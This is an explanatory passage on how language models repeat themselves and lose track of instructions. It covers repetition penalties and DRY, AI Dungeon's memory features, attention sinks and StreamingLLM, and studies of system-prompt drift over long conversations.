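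OpenAI's interfaces offer presence and frequency penalties, which subtract from a token's score. The presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount if the token has already appeared, and the frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) traced another problem with the corrected repetition penalty to the arbitrary zero point of the scores. If a used token has a score of 2 and an unused one has 1, a penalty of θ = 1.3 lowers the used token's score to 1.54, which is still the higher of the two. Adding 10 to both original scores leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but the penalty then lowers the used token's score from 12 to 9.2, below the other's 11. Models differ widely in where their scores lie, so the same setting can be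 mild on one and drastic on another. In tests on five models, shifting all the scores changed 58–96% of the tokens that greedy decoding chose at θ = 1.3, but none when a presence penalty was used instead.

The penalty does the most damage to formats that require repetition. JSON, a common data format, uses the same brackets, commas and quotation marks repeatedly, and the penalty lowers their scores as it does for any other used token. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model, fill in 200 real JSON templates. Without a penalty, 97% of the results were valid, compared with 23% at θ = 1.3. The model's top score was typically about 25, and dividing that by 1.3 lowers it by nearly 6 points, so an unused token can beat a bracket that was 300 times as probable before the penalty.

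At θ = 1.1, 95.5% of the JSON was still valid, but the same model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell from 59% to 47%. Hollows found the same formula in 15 programs for running models, including Ollama, which applies θ = 1.1 by default.

Choosing a better penalty strength is difficult. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang found that excessive penalties lead to overly short sentences, and they proposed ignoring distant tokens to make the choice easier. But when Hollows generated JSON with the default in the program llama.cpp, which penalises only the last 64 tokens, valid output at θ = 1.3 fell to 12%, because recent tokens in JSON are mostly the ones needed next.

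### DRY: penalising only the continuation of a match

In 2024 the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed a more selective penalty called DRY, for "Don't Repeat Yourself". For each token that could come next, DRY checks whether the end of the text matches an earlier passage that the same token followed. If the match is n tokens long and n is at least L, DRY subtracts

λβ^(n − L)

from the token's score. All other scores stay as they are.

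Suppose the lighthouse story began "The keeper climbs the stairs" and has now reached "The keeper climbs the" again. If each word is one token, the match is four tokens long, and "stairs" would extend it. With λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2, DRY subtracts 2.45 from the score of "stairs". After "She painted the", only "the" matches, so DRY subtracts nothing. A repetition penalty would lower the score of "stairs" in both places.

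The penalty grows fast enough to overcome self-reinforcement, from 7.5 for a match of six tokens to about 70 for a match of ten. In the invented example above, a penalty of 7.5 would reduce a probability of 0.999 to about 0.36.

Tables and scripts also contain exact repeats, such as a speaker's name at the start of every line. DRY therefore uses sequence breakers, usually the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. It never penalises a breaker, and a match cannot extend across one.

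Many people were already using DRY when *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, August 2026) reported the first controlled test of it. Weidmann invented DRY, but a co-author designed and ran the experiments. The team generated 16,566 texts with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and counted how often a new token extended a match of at least four tokens with earlier text. This happened at 12.4% of steps without any penalty, 8.3% with a repetition penalty and 6.5% with DRY, which is 47% lower than without a penalty. As a placebo, they changed scores as often as DRY does, but on randomly chosen tokens. The rate was then 12.1%, so DRY's effect must come from the matching.

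They also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger model, on general knowledge questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8k). One alternative was n-gram blocking, which prevents any four-token sequence from occurring twice.

| Method | Steps extending a match | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8% | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 6.5% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| N-gram blocking | 3.5% | 71.4% | 81.2% |
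| DRY | 4.2% | 79.1% | 92.0% |

Blocking prevented the most repetition but lowered mathematics scores by almost 11 points, while DRY barely lowered them. Human judges preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of pairs and the repetition penalty's in 8%. They complained that the repetition penalty broke bulleted lists and mixed up speakers' names.

DRY's good formatting depends on its breakers. On prompts that asked for tables and dialogue, DRY penalised a token the format required at 1.2% of steps with breakers and 28.4% without them. Even with breakers, DRY roughly halved repetition on prompts that called for repetition, such as songs with refrains. The repetition measure does not distinguish a loop from a refrain.

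DRY probably works less well on code, and Weidmann and colleagues report no programming benchmark. A long function name takes several tokens and must be spelled the same way every time, but the usual breakers don't include brackets or underscores. DRY could therefore make a model more likely to misspell a name it has already used.

The test also provides little evidence about long text, since no output in the main experiment exceeded 256 tokens and DRY searched only the last 1,024 tokens for matches. DRY would miss a loop with a cycle longer than that. It would also miss a loop that changes a few words on every pass, because it reacts only to exact repeats.

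## 2020–2023: Dropping the oldest text, and why the first tokens mattered

GPT-2's loops appeared in texts of a few hundred tokens, well inside its window. Programs that used such models for longer writing also had to deal with text that no longer fit in the window. Even OpenAI's GPT-3, launched in 2020, could take in only slightly more than 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words according to The Long Context, and many short stories are longer than that.

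### AI Dungeon

The best-documented early case is AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types any action and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, released it in April 2019. At each step, the first version gave GPT-2 only the initial prompt, the last block of story and the player's last action, according to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019). A character from two blocks earlier was therefore lost unless the last block mentioned them.

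A second version with a larger GPT-2 followed in December. It used more of the earlier text, though accounts differ on how much. The news item *here be dragons* reports that it used the previous ten prompts plus the original opening, while *2019*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, describes a later expansion to the last eight exchanges.

Players of AI Dungeon 2 (2019) soon ran into loops. In the comments on its release page, one player reported them after 15 to 20 prompts and another after six or seven actions. A third entered "go home to mom" and got "You feel strong" about a dozen times, and several further actions stopped the loop only briefly, if at all. Someone who typed "stop repeating myself" repeatedly got "You stop repeating yourself" in response.

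The comments don't establish the cause. But if the game already kept eight or ten exchanges, it had dropped nothing after six or seven actions, so truncation could not explain those loops. Self-reinforcement probably explains them, because each looping reply went back into the input and gave the model more copies of the repeated text to continue from. Walton had even added a repetition penalty modelled on the one in *CTRL*.

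In August 2020 Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), wrote that AI Dungeon used only the last 1,000 tokens or so, about half of GPT-3's window. Longer inputs cost more, and AI Dungeon's *What is the Memory System?*, from Latitude, the company Walton founded to run the game, still gives this as a reason for the game's limits.

To players, all this looked like forgetfulness. Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* gives two explanations. The first is that the model cannot see far back, so it loses details from deleted text. The second is that it tends to reuse the text it can see, so once the name Bob appears, other characters may end up being called Bob too.

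Chat programs dropped old text in much the same way. The London School of Economics warned readers that ChatGPT gave no alert when this began, so they could not tell why it had stopped following their original instructions.

### Pinned notes and their price

AI Dungeon let players pin text to keep it from being dropped. *What is Memory?* describes a Memory field, which the software puts at the beginning of every input, followed by as much recent story as fits. World Info entries hold details that the software adds only when the story has recently mentioned their subject. Players could also view exactly what the model received, to check whether a forgotten detail had been in the input.

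The Author's Note is a shorter field for genre, style and tone, limited to 300 characters. The software inserts it near the end of the input, close to where the model starts writing. AI Dungeon's *What is Author's Note?* explains that the software also puts the note in square brackets because authors in the training stories often used them for remarks about a story. This made the model more likely to treat the note as a description of what should come next than as part of the plot.

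Pinned text takes space from the story. The Memory field could hold up to 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, and free players had a window of 1,024 tokens, so a full field would have left almost no room for anything else. Latitude recommended staying under 1,000 characters, which was still about a quarter of the window.

Pinned facts did not always work either. Latitude guaranteed that Memory would stay in the input, but not that the model would use it. The company also warned on its help page that the model ignored negatives at the start of the input. "The dog can't talk" would associate the dog with talking, so Latitude advised players to write "The dog only barks" instead. By the same logic, a note that the lighthouse keeper must never have a name could make a name more likely, and "Everyone calls her the keeper" would be safer. Researchers have since studied how instructions lose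 influence on a model while they are still in its input.

### Two ways to slide a window

AI Dungeon sent the whole shortened text to the model with each action. Engineers who wanted a model to run continuously could do so with less computation by deleting old entries from the KV cache and keeping the rest. Both methods leave the same text in the window, but their results were very different.

The difference comes from attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For the token it is processing, the model computes a set of numbers called a query. It scores every token in view by comparing the query with that token's key, another set of numbers. The softmax formula, which also turns scores into probabilities when the model picks a word, converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. The model then uses the weights to average the tokens' values,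 a third set of numbers. Each layer does this in many separate units called attention heads.

With recomputation, the software runs the model on the recent text from scratch for every new token. For a window of 1,024 tokens, each attention head compares every token with all those before it, which takes about 525,000 comparisons. With window attention, the software reuses the stored keys and values, deletes the oldest and compares only the newest token with the rest, which takes about 1,000 comparisons.

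Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that recomputation is slow but stable, while window attention can collapse as soon as the first token leaves the cache. They measured performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a real text, so lower is better.

Xiao and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Its perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. The cache was the same size both times, and the content of the first four tokens can hardly help a model predict text tens of thousands of tokens later.

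To check whether the content of those tokens mattered, they replaced all four with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original tokens. The model needed some tokens in the first positions, but their content made little difference.

### Attention sinks

The first tokens matter because attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to assign weight even when nothing in the earlier text is useful to it. Xiao and colleagues found that most heads then put the weight on the first few tokens, which they named attention sinks. All later tokens can attend to the first ones, which makes them the easiest for the model to learn to use as sinks.

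In softmax, the weight of token i is

e^(x(i)) / (e^(x(1)) + Σ e^(x(j))), with the sum running over all tokens j after the first,

where x(i) is the token's score. When x(1) is much larger than the other scores, the first term makes up most of the denominator. Suppose it is 90, one recent token contributes 4 and all the others together contribute 6. The weights are then 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06. If the software deletes the first token, the denominator shrinks from 100 to 10 and the remaining weights become 0.40 and 0.60. Every recent token now counts ten times as much, though nothing about those tokens has changed.

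In Llama-2-7B, the first token often received more than half of all attention, even from a token 4,096 positions into the text. This pattern held in every layer except the bottom two, so deleting the sink disturbs nearly every layer. Recomputation avoids this because the model processes the remaining text as if it were new, so the oldest remaining token can serve as the sink.

The damage varied a great deal between models. Xiao and colleagues measured these perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books, keeping the total cache size constant for each model:

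| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Falcon got noticeably worse without its first tokens but didn't collapse. Llama-2 needed to keep several of them, and Xiao and colleagues suspect this is because its training texts didn't all start with the same token.

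This kind of collapse cannot explain AI Dungeon's loops, since the game had the model process its input from the beginning at every step.

### StreamingLLM

The remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens permanently and slides the window over the rest. It needs no retraining.

StreamingLLM also renumbers the tokens. Suppose the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the model is processing token 9. StreamingLLM gives these eight tokens the positions 0 to 7, closing the gap left by tokens 4 and 5. With the original numbers, the distance between the sinks and the newest token would keep growing until it exceeded any distance used in training. In models like Llama-2, which mark positions by rotating the keys, StreamingLLM stores the keys unrotated and applies the new positions at every step.

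Xiao and colleagues ran StreamingLLM on 100 books joined end to end, more than 4 million tokens. Perplexity stayed stable throughout for models from four families, including Llama-2-70B. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times faster per token than recomputation and used about as much memory.

However, the 4 million tokens came from books written by people. The model predicted each next token but never continued from its own output, so the test could not show whether a model would drift or loop when generating that much text.

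Perplexity is also a poor measure of memory, because most words can be predicted from recent text alone. Doubling Llama-2-7B's cache from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens raised its perplexity slightly, from 9.08 to 9.59. Since the extra history didn't improve the score, low perplexity isn't evidence that the model can still use the beginning of the text.

### What the model could no longer answer

Xiao and colleagues also tested question answering by joining thousands of unrelated science questions into one stream. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.37% of the easier set correctly, about the same as when it received each question separately. With plain window attention, it answered 0.12% correctly. None of the questions depended on earlier parts of the stream, so the test showed that the model still worked but did not measure whether it could recall earlier text.

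Their second test, StreamEval, did require memory. The model received a stream of short lines, each 23 tokens long, and had to answer questions about a line a fixed distance back. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct, a version with a longer window, at different cache sizes:

| Distance to the answer | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.80% | 84.60% | 77.65% |
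| 1,840 tokens | 75.30% | 77.15% | 73.80% |
| 2,300 tokens | 0% | 61.60% | 40.50% |
| 4,600 tokens | 0% | 0% | 46.90% |
| 13,800 tokens | 0% | 0% | 28.50% |
| 18,400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy falls to exactly zero once the answer is outside the cache. The model computed the stored values of recent tokens while older text was still in the cache, so those values could in principle have retained some information from that text after its own entries were gone, but in this test they retained nothing usable.

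The table also shows losses in accuracy that deletion cannot explain. At 2,300 tokens, the two larger caches both contain the answer, but accuracy drops from 61.60% with the smaller of the two to 40.50% with the larger, because more surrounding text made the same line harder to use.

Keeping four sink tokens is therefore very different from pinning an instruction. In the lighthouse story, they might cover "Write a present-tense", and the rest of the instruction would be lost. Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, using a cache of about 3,500 tokens. Keeping the first 1,750 tokens and the last 1,750 scored higher on all six tasks than keeping the first 4 and the last 3,496. On questions about long stories, the scores were 18.2 and 11.6 respectively. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of important information from the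 start of the prompt.

### Changing attention itself

Developers can also train a model with a dedicated sink. Xiao and colleagues did this with small models by adding an extra token to the start of every training text. Keeping this one token gave a perplexity of 18.01, while an ordinary model needed several of its first tokens to reach 18.05. But deleting the extra token raised perplexity to 1,235, far more than the 27.87 of the ordinary model without its first tokens.

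A learned sink avoids that risk because it is part of the formula rather than the text. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes it as an extra trained score paired with a value of zero, so it takes up weight but adds nothing to the result. In the earlier example, a learned sink that contributes 90 to the denominator would keep the recent weights at 0.04 and 0.06 no matter which tokens the software deleted.

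Gated attention removes most of the need for an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of each attention head by gate values between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. When a head's output isn't useful for that token, the gate can scale it toward zero, so the head doesn't need to put its attention on the first token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

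It is less clear whether sinks harm a model that still has all its text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) argues that using the first token as a sink makes it harder for attention to tell other tokens apart, especially in long texts. Qiu and colleagues' results support this only in part. On RULER, a test of finding and using facts in long inputs, their models scored about the same with the gate (79.77) as without it (79.50) at 32,000 tokens, the longest input they were trained on. When Qiu and colleagues stretched the window to 128,000 tokens without further training, the models scored 58.82 with the gate and 31.65 without it. They suggest that sinks adapt badly when the position information changes.

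Sinks also depend on how a model is trained. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that they mostly disappeared when training scored only predictions with a long stretch of text before them. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that sinks move around in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time, and that removing them does little harm.

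Newer models combine several of these changes. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has a window of a million tokens, uses ordinary attention with a gate in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 compress all the text so far into a fixed-size state. This saves a lot of memory, but the state can lose an early instruction even if the software never deletes any text.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, set out to test this design. Despite the title, they tested only models of about a million parameters, at lengths up to 768 tokens. The paper includes a plan for testing Kimi K3 at full length but reports no results from it.

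Their clearest finding was that the training task changed how much attention the first token received. When a small model had to predict every token, 31.6% of its attention went to the first one. When the same model was trained only to answer the final question, the share was 4.9%, and the model answered about equally well. The gate's effect was inconclusive. The share was 26.1% with the gate and 31.6% without it, but repeated training runs of the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates also stayed mostly open, unlike those in Qiu and colleagues' much larger model.

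Rizwan and colleagues conclude that removing the sink and getting a model to use its whole window evenly are separate problems. That is plausible, but their evidence is thin. The models with ordinary attention answered 26–35% of questions correctly, and returning any of the possible answers in the text would have scored 25%. They also describe the gated model as much better at recalling the end of a 768-token text than the beginning, but in their own table it scored 35.7% for the first quarter and 35.9% for the last.

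## 2024–2026: Instructions that weaken while still in view

A longer window delays when the software has to cut the history. This would solve the problem of lost instructions only if models followed every instruction still in the window. In Xiao and colleagues' recall test, a larger cache made the same line of text harder to use, which gave a reason to doubt that they would. From 2024, researchers tested instruction-following directly, mostly in conversations short enough that the instruction never left the input.

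### Two chatbots in conversation

Developers usually control a chatbot through a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the first careful measurement of how long a model keeps following its system prompt. They had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user and might be told to respond with lots of joy. The other was the assistant being tested and might be told to reply only in French.

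The two models talked for eight rounds. Li and colleagues then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a short program to score the assistant's answer from 0 to 1. For the French rule, the score was the probability that the answer was in French. The test questions never became part of the conversation, so a test at round 3 could not affect round 4.

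The team wrote 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to memorise. In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, the assistant gradually stopped following its own prompt, and the decline was significant within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt.

The assistant also began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, which was never in its input. It could have picked this up only from the other chatbot's messages, so text in the window can act as a competing instruction even if nobody meant it as one. For example, an assistant told to speak French might gradually stop speaking French and become joyful if the other chatbot was told to be joyful.

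### Attention decay and split-softmax

Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt was getting less attention. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they summed the attention weights on all the system prompt's tokens. Over 12 conversations this share, π, fell, and they call this decline attention decay.

Some decline is expected as the text grows. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of it in a text of 1,000 tokens and 5% in a text of 2,000. Instead, π stayed almost constant while the assistant wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified transformer. In its internal representation, the model's own text stays close to the system prompt, while messages from outside can introduce something new and draw attention away.

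Their remedy, split-softmax, increases the system prompt's share from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. Each weight changes as follows:

new weight of a system prompt token = old weight × π^k / π

new weight of any other token = old weight × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

Setting k = 1 changes nothing, while k = 0.5 raises a share of 0.10 to 0.32 and a share of 0.01 to 0.10. The boost is proportionally largest where the system prompt has lost the most attention, and the weights still add up to 1.

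The boost made the model worse at general knowledge questions (MMLU), so Li and colleagues compared it with other remedies at the same loss in MMLU score. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its system prompt as the alternatives did, and worked best early in a conversation. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better later, but took up a substantial part of the context window. A third method, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference, was very effective in the first round but much less so afterwards.

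This evidence doesn't prove that attention decay causes drift. Li and colleagues point out that they only observed the two occurring together, and boosting attention could reduce drift even if something else caused it.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) ran a more direct test on small models. Xiang followed two different prompts with the same human-written text and compared the model's internal states, so any difference had to come from the prompts. This difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In the deeper layers of trained models, α was about 0.55–0.7. At α = 0.6, about two thirds of the difference remains each time t doubles. The difference faded equally fast whether the prompts were unrelated sentences or sentences that differed in one word.

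Xiang then added log(n/P) to the attention score of each prompt token, where n is the length of the text so far and P is the length of the prompt. This multiplies the token's weight by n/P before softmax normalizes the weights. If attention were otherwise even, a prompt much shorter than the text would then get about half the attention, however long the text grew. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. As a control, Xiang boosted an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt, and α fell only to 0.53.

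This is good evidence that dilution causes the fading in these models, although the full boost also raised perplexity by 16%. The largest model Xiang measured has only 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang also found that attention weights are a poor guide to how much of the prompt a trained model still uses, because attention sinks take up weight without carrying information. This weakens the evidence from the single attention head that Li and colleagues examined.

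Xiang told a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A half-strength boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. As a side effect, the share of a larger Qwen model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to at least 56%.

Some information about a prompt can also remain in the text the model has written. Xiang trained a simple classifier to identify which of two prompts had produced a passage. After 512 tokens, it could still distinguish prompts in different languages with over 80% accuracy, but not prompts that differed in a detail or in genre.

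### Rules that require and rules that forbid

If a model picks up patterns such as its language from its own earlier output, rules that require specific text should last longer than bans. Each time the model follows a rule to start every reply with "STATUS:", it adds an example to the history that it can copy later, whereas following a ban on bullet points, or the ban on naming the lighthouse keeper, adds no such example.

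Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compared the two kinds of rule. In each run, an agent investigated a fault in a simulated web application. At turn 2 it read a policy file with eight rules, three of which required something in every response and five of which forbade something. The user then kept asking it to continue, and at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 asked for a detailed report on the incident. A program checked the report against each rule. Mistral Large 3 did this 30 times at each depth, with the following results:

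| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Truncation was not a factor, since even the longest inputs had only about 35,000 tokens. But the main result, a fall from 73% to 20%, concerns only one ban. The ban on code blocks also weakened, while the other three held up well. Bullet points suit a detailed report far more than the word "however" does, so how strongly the task favors the banned item may matter as much as the type of rule.

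Qwen 3.5 fell from 60% to 10% on the bullet-point rule, but it also left out the required "[AUDIT-OK]" in more than half of its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules every time. Gamage tested twelve models but gives rule-by-rule results for only four, three of which show the asymmetry.

Gamage thinks the main cause is dilution of attention but accepts that the experiment cannot separate this from a rival explanation, the influence of the visible examples. Gamage argues that the examples are not the main cause, because some models followed the required rules unreliably at first, although examples should have helped them too. This argument is weak because examples have to accumulate before they can help. Nemotron 120B included the incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5 and 100% at turn 25, as would be expected if accumulating examples helped.

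A direct test would give the model a flawless history at turn 25 and check whether it still broke the ban. Gamage left this for later work, but two other studies changed or controlled the earlier replies. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) tested spoken conversations in which the earlier replies already followed the rules. Models followed instructions at least as well in longer conversations as in shorter ones. *IHDec* (2026) tested conversations in which the user's demands conflict with the system prompt. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with ones written without those demands, obedience declined less over the conversation. So earlier replies influence obedience, but neither study compares required actions with prohibitions. Breaking a ban also leaves an example of the error in the context, and models tend to repeat errors that appear there.

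Gamage also varied the amount of other text. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, lowered obedience to the bullet-point ban at turn 5 from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. In a statistical analysis, the number of tokens predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. In the two models that also received neutral filler of similar length, the filler did much less harm than the realistic tool descriptions, so the content of the extra text seems to matter as well as its length.

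Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral, but reports no experiment that tried this.

### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue more optimistically that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower.

They measured drift by comparing the model under test with GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation together with the user's original goal. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

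D = Σ q(i) log(q(i)/p(i))

Here q(i) is the probability the tested model gives to token i, and p(i) is the probability GPT-4.1 gives to it. If the two models agree completely, D is 0. In the harbour example, suppose GPT-4.1 gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to "still", "empty" and "gone", while the tested model gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. D is then about 0.35.

Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next with a recurrence equation:

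D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

D(t) is the divergence at turn t. The function g is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence. η(t) is random variation of limited size, for example from sampling. δ(t) is the effect of a reminder, or 0 if there is no reminder.

If g(D), the expected change in drift D per turn, were always positive, drift would keep growing. If g is positive when D is small and negative when D is large, D moves towards a level at which the expected change is 0. For example, if g(D) = 6 − 0.5D, with no randomness and no reminders, D goes from 4 to 8, 10 and 11 and approaches 12. A reminder that reduces D by 2 at every turn would lower the final level to 8, but D would climb back to 12 if the reminders stopped.

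In the first experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. The rules required exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100–200 words, but the user made conflicting requests, such as for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In the second, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a purchase, in simulated conversations from the τ-bench benchmark. The tested models were Qwen2-7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

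The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the rewriting task, its running average settled at about 17.5 for the smaller Llama and 15 for the larger one. In τ-bench, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6–12%. Their effect was clearer when OpenAI's o1 model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's character and goal. The ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

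The evidence for a stable level of divergence is weaker than the evidence for reminders. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change in divergence between turns, where D is the current divergence, and interpreted a negative b as a force that pulls the model back. Without reminders, b was between −0.96 and −1.43. But values that vary at random around a fixed average also give a b of −1, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. The fit is evidence against runaway drift, but only weak evidence that anything pulls the model back.

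Two of the fits with reminders are hard to reconcile with the theory. For the smaller Llama, b was −2.44, and the equation predicts swings that grow every turn whenever b is below −2. For the larger Llama, the estimated stable level rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. Eight turns are also too few to show what happens in a long conversation.

A model that breaks a rule in every reply might have a constant divergence, so stability doesn't show that a model is following its instructions. Li and colleagues measured obedience, while Dongre and colleagues measured distance from another model. An instruction could therefore weaken over the first few rounds and then level off without contradicting either study.

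### Long inputs

Research on long documents had already found that models use some parts of the window better than others. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) summarises the best-known study, *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023), as showing that models find it harder to use information in the middle of a prompt than near the beginning or end. An instruction at the very start is therefore relatively well placed, but a rule the user adds halfway through a long session may not be. Zhu and Yuan also cite 2024 work by Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, who found that models reason less well as the input grows, even when it contains everything they need.

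Conversations add a further difficulty, because the user often supplies the task in pieces. Laban and colleagues studied this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). According to Dongre and colleagues, that study showed that a model's output gradually departs from what came earlier in the conversation. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports that the answers in Laban's study also grew longer as the conversation went on.

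That paper's own experiments also revealed questions one part at a time, but the answers became shorter. Accuracy rose from 34% on the first attempt to 51% on the sixth, then fell to 26% on the tenth. At first, the added information evidently helped more than the longer history hurt. The later fall is harder to interpret because the conversations that reached a tenth attempt may have involved harder questions.

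### Longer conversations and newer models

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, extended the test to 50 turns. They took rules from real chats, such as not using any pronouns, and had simulated users give them to 11 models. Another model judged whether each reply followed all the rules then in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last:

| How the user gave the rules | Average of all models | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) |
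|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | about 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three rules, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

Truncation may explain some of this, because Canaverde and colleagues used a sliding window when a conversation outgrew a model's limit. It should not explain the last row, where every rule in force was at most 15 turns old. The drop for rules added one at a time is also partly because three rules are harder to follow than one.

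When the user replaced a rule with a new one, the models' accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. But it then often fell faster than it had after the first turn.

Zhu and Yuan found much less decline in seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each conversation had one standing rule, and a reply succeeded only if it followed the rule and did what the user had just asked. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash never failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%. In a longer test of the other six models, with rules about numbers, formats and logic, the models followed the rules 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50.

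These samples are small, and the paper's figures for individual types of rule contradict each other, but the overall scores suggest that early instructions now last far longer in some models than they did in LLaMA2. Voice agents also vary by model. *IHBench* (2026) found that 24 of 26 configurations became worse at their task as the conversation lengthened, but OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2 did not.

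Zhu and Yuan also checked whether the models had lost track of the rule. After each failure, they copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to state the rule, which was still in the context window. It could do so in 70 of 79 cases (88.6%). With numerical rules at turn 50, all the failures involved counting something within the reply, which suggests that the model had trouble carrying out the rule rather than remembering it.

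Unclear instructions can also cause behavior that looks like drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that managed a budget and a stock portfolio. GPT-5-Mini sometimes strayed from its goal, but followed it consistently once the system prompt specified that the budget included stocks the agent already held.

Restating the rule helps in many of these cases. When Zhu and Yuan did this, they recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. But if the user had changed the rule and the software kept repeating the old version, the model followed the old version in 74% of cases. Software that repeats an instruction therefore needs a way to detect when the user withdraws it.

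The software can also fail to supply the rule at all. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to start every response with the letter O. A program that searches the history for text related to the latest question is likely to miss this instruction, because it shares almost no words with the question. The paper's system stores standing instructions separately from the rest of the chat. Removing that store lowered the system's score for following instructions from 8.18 to 1.95.

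## 2024–2026: Text that a model rewrites again and again

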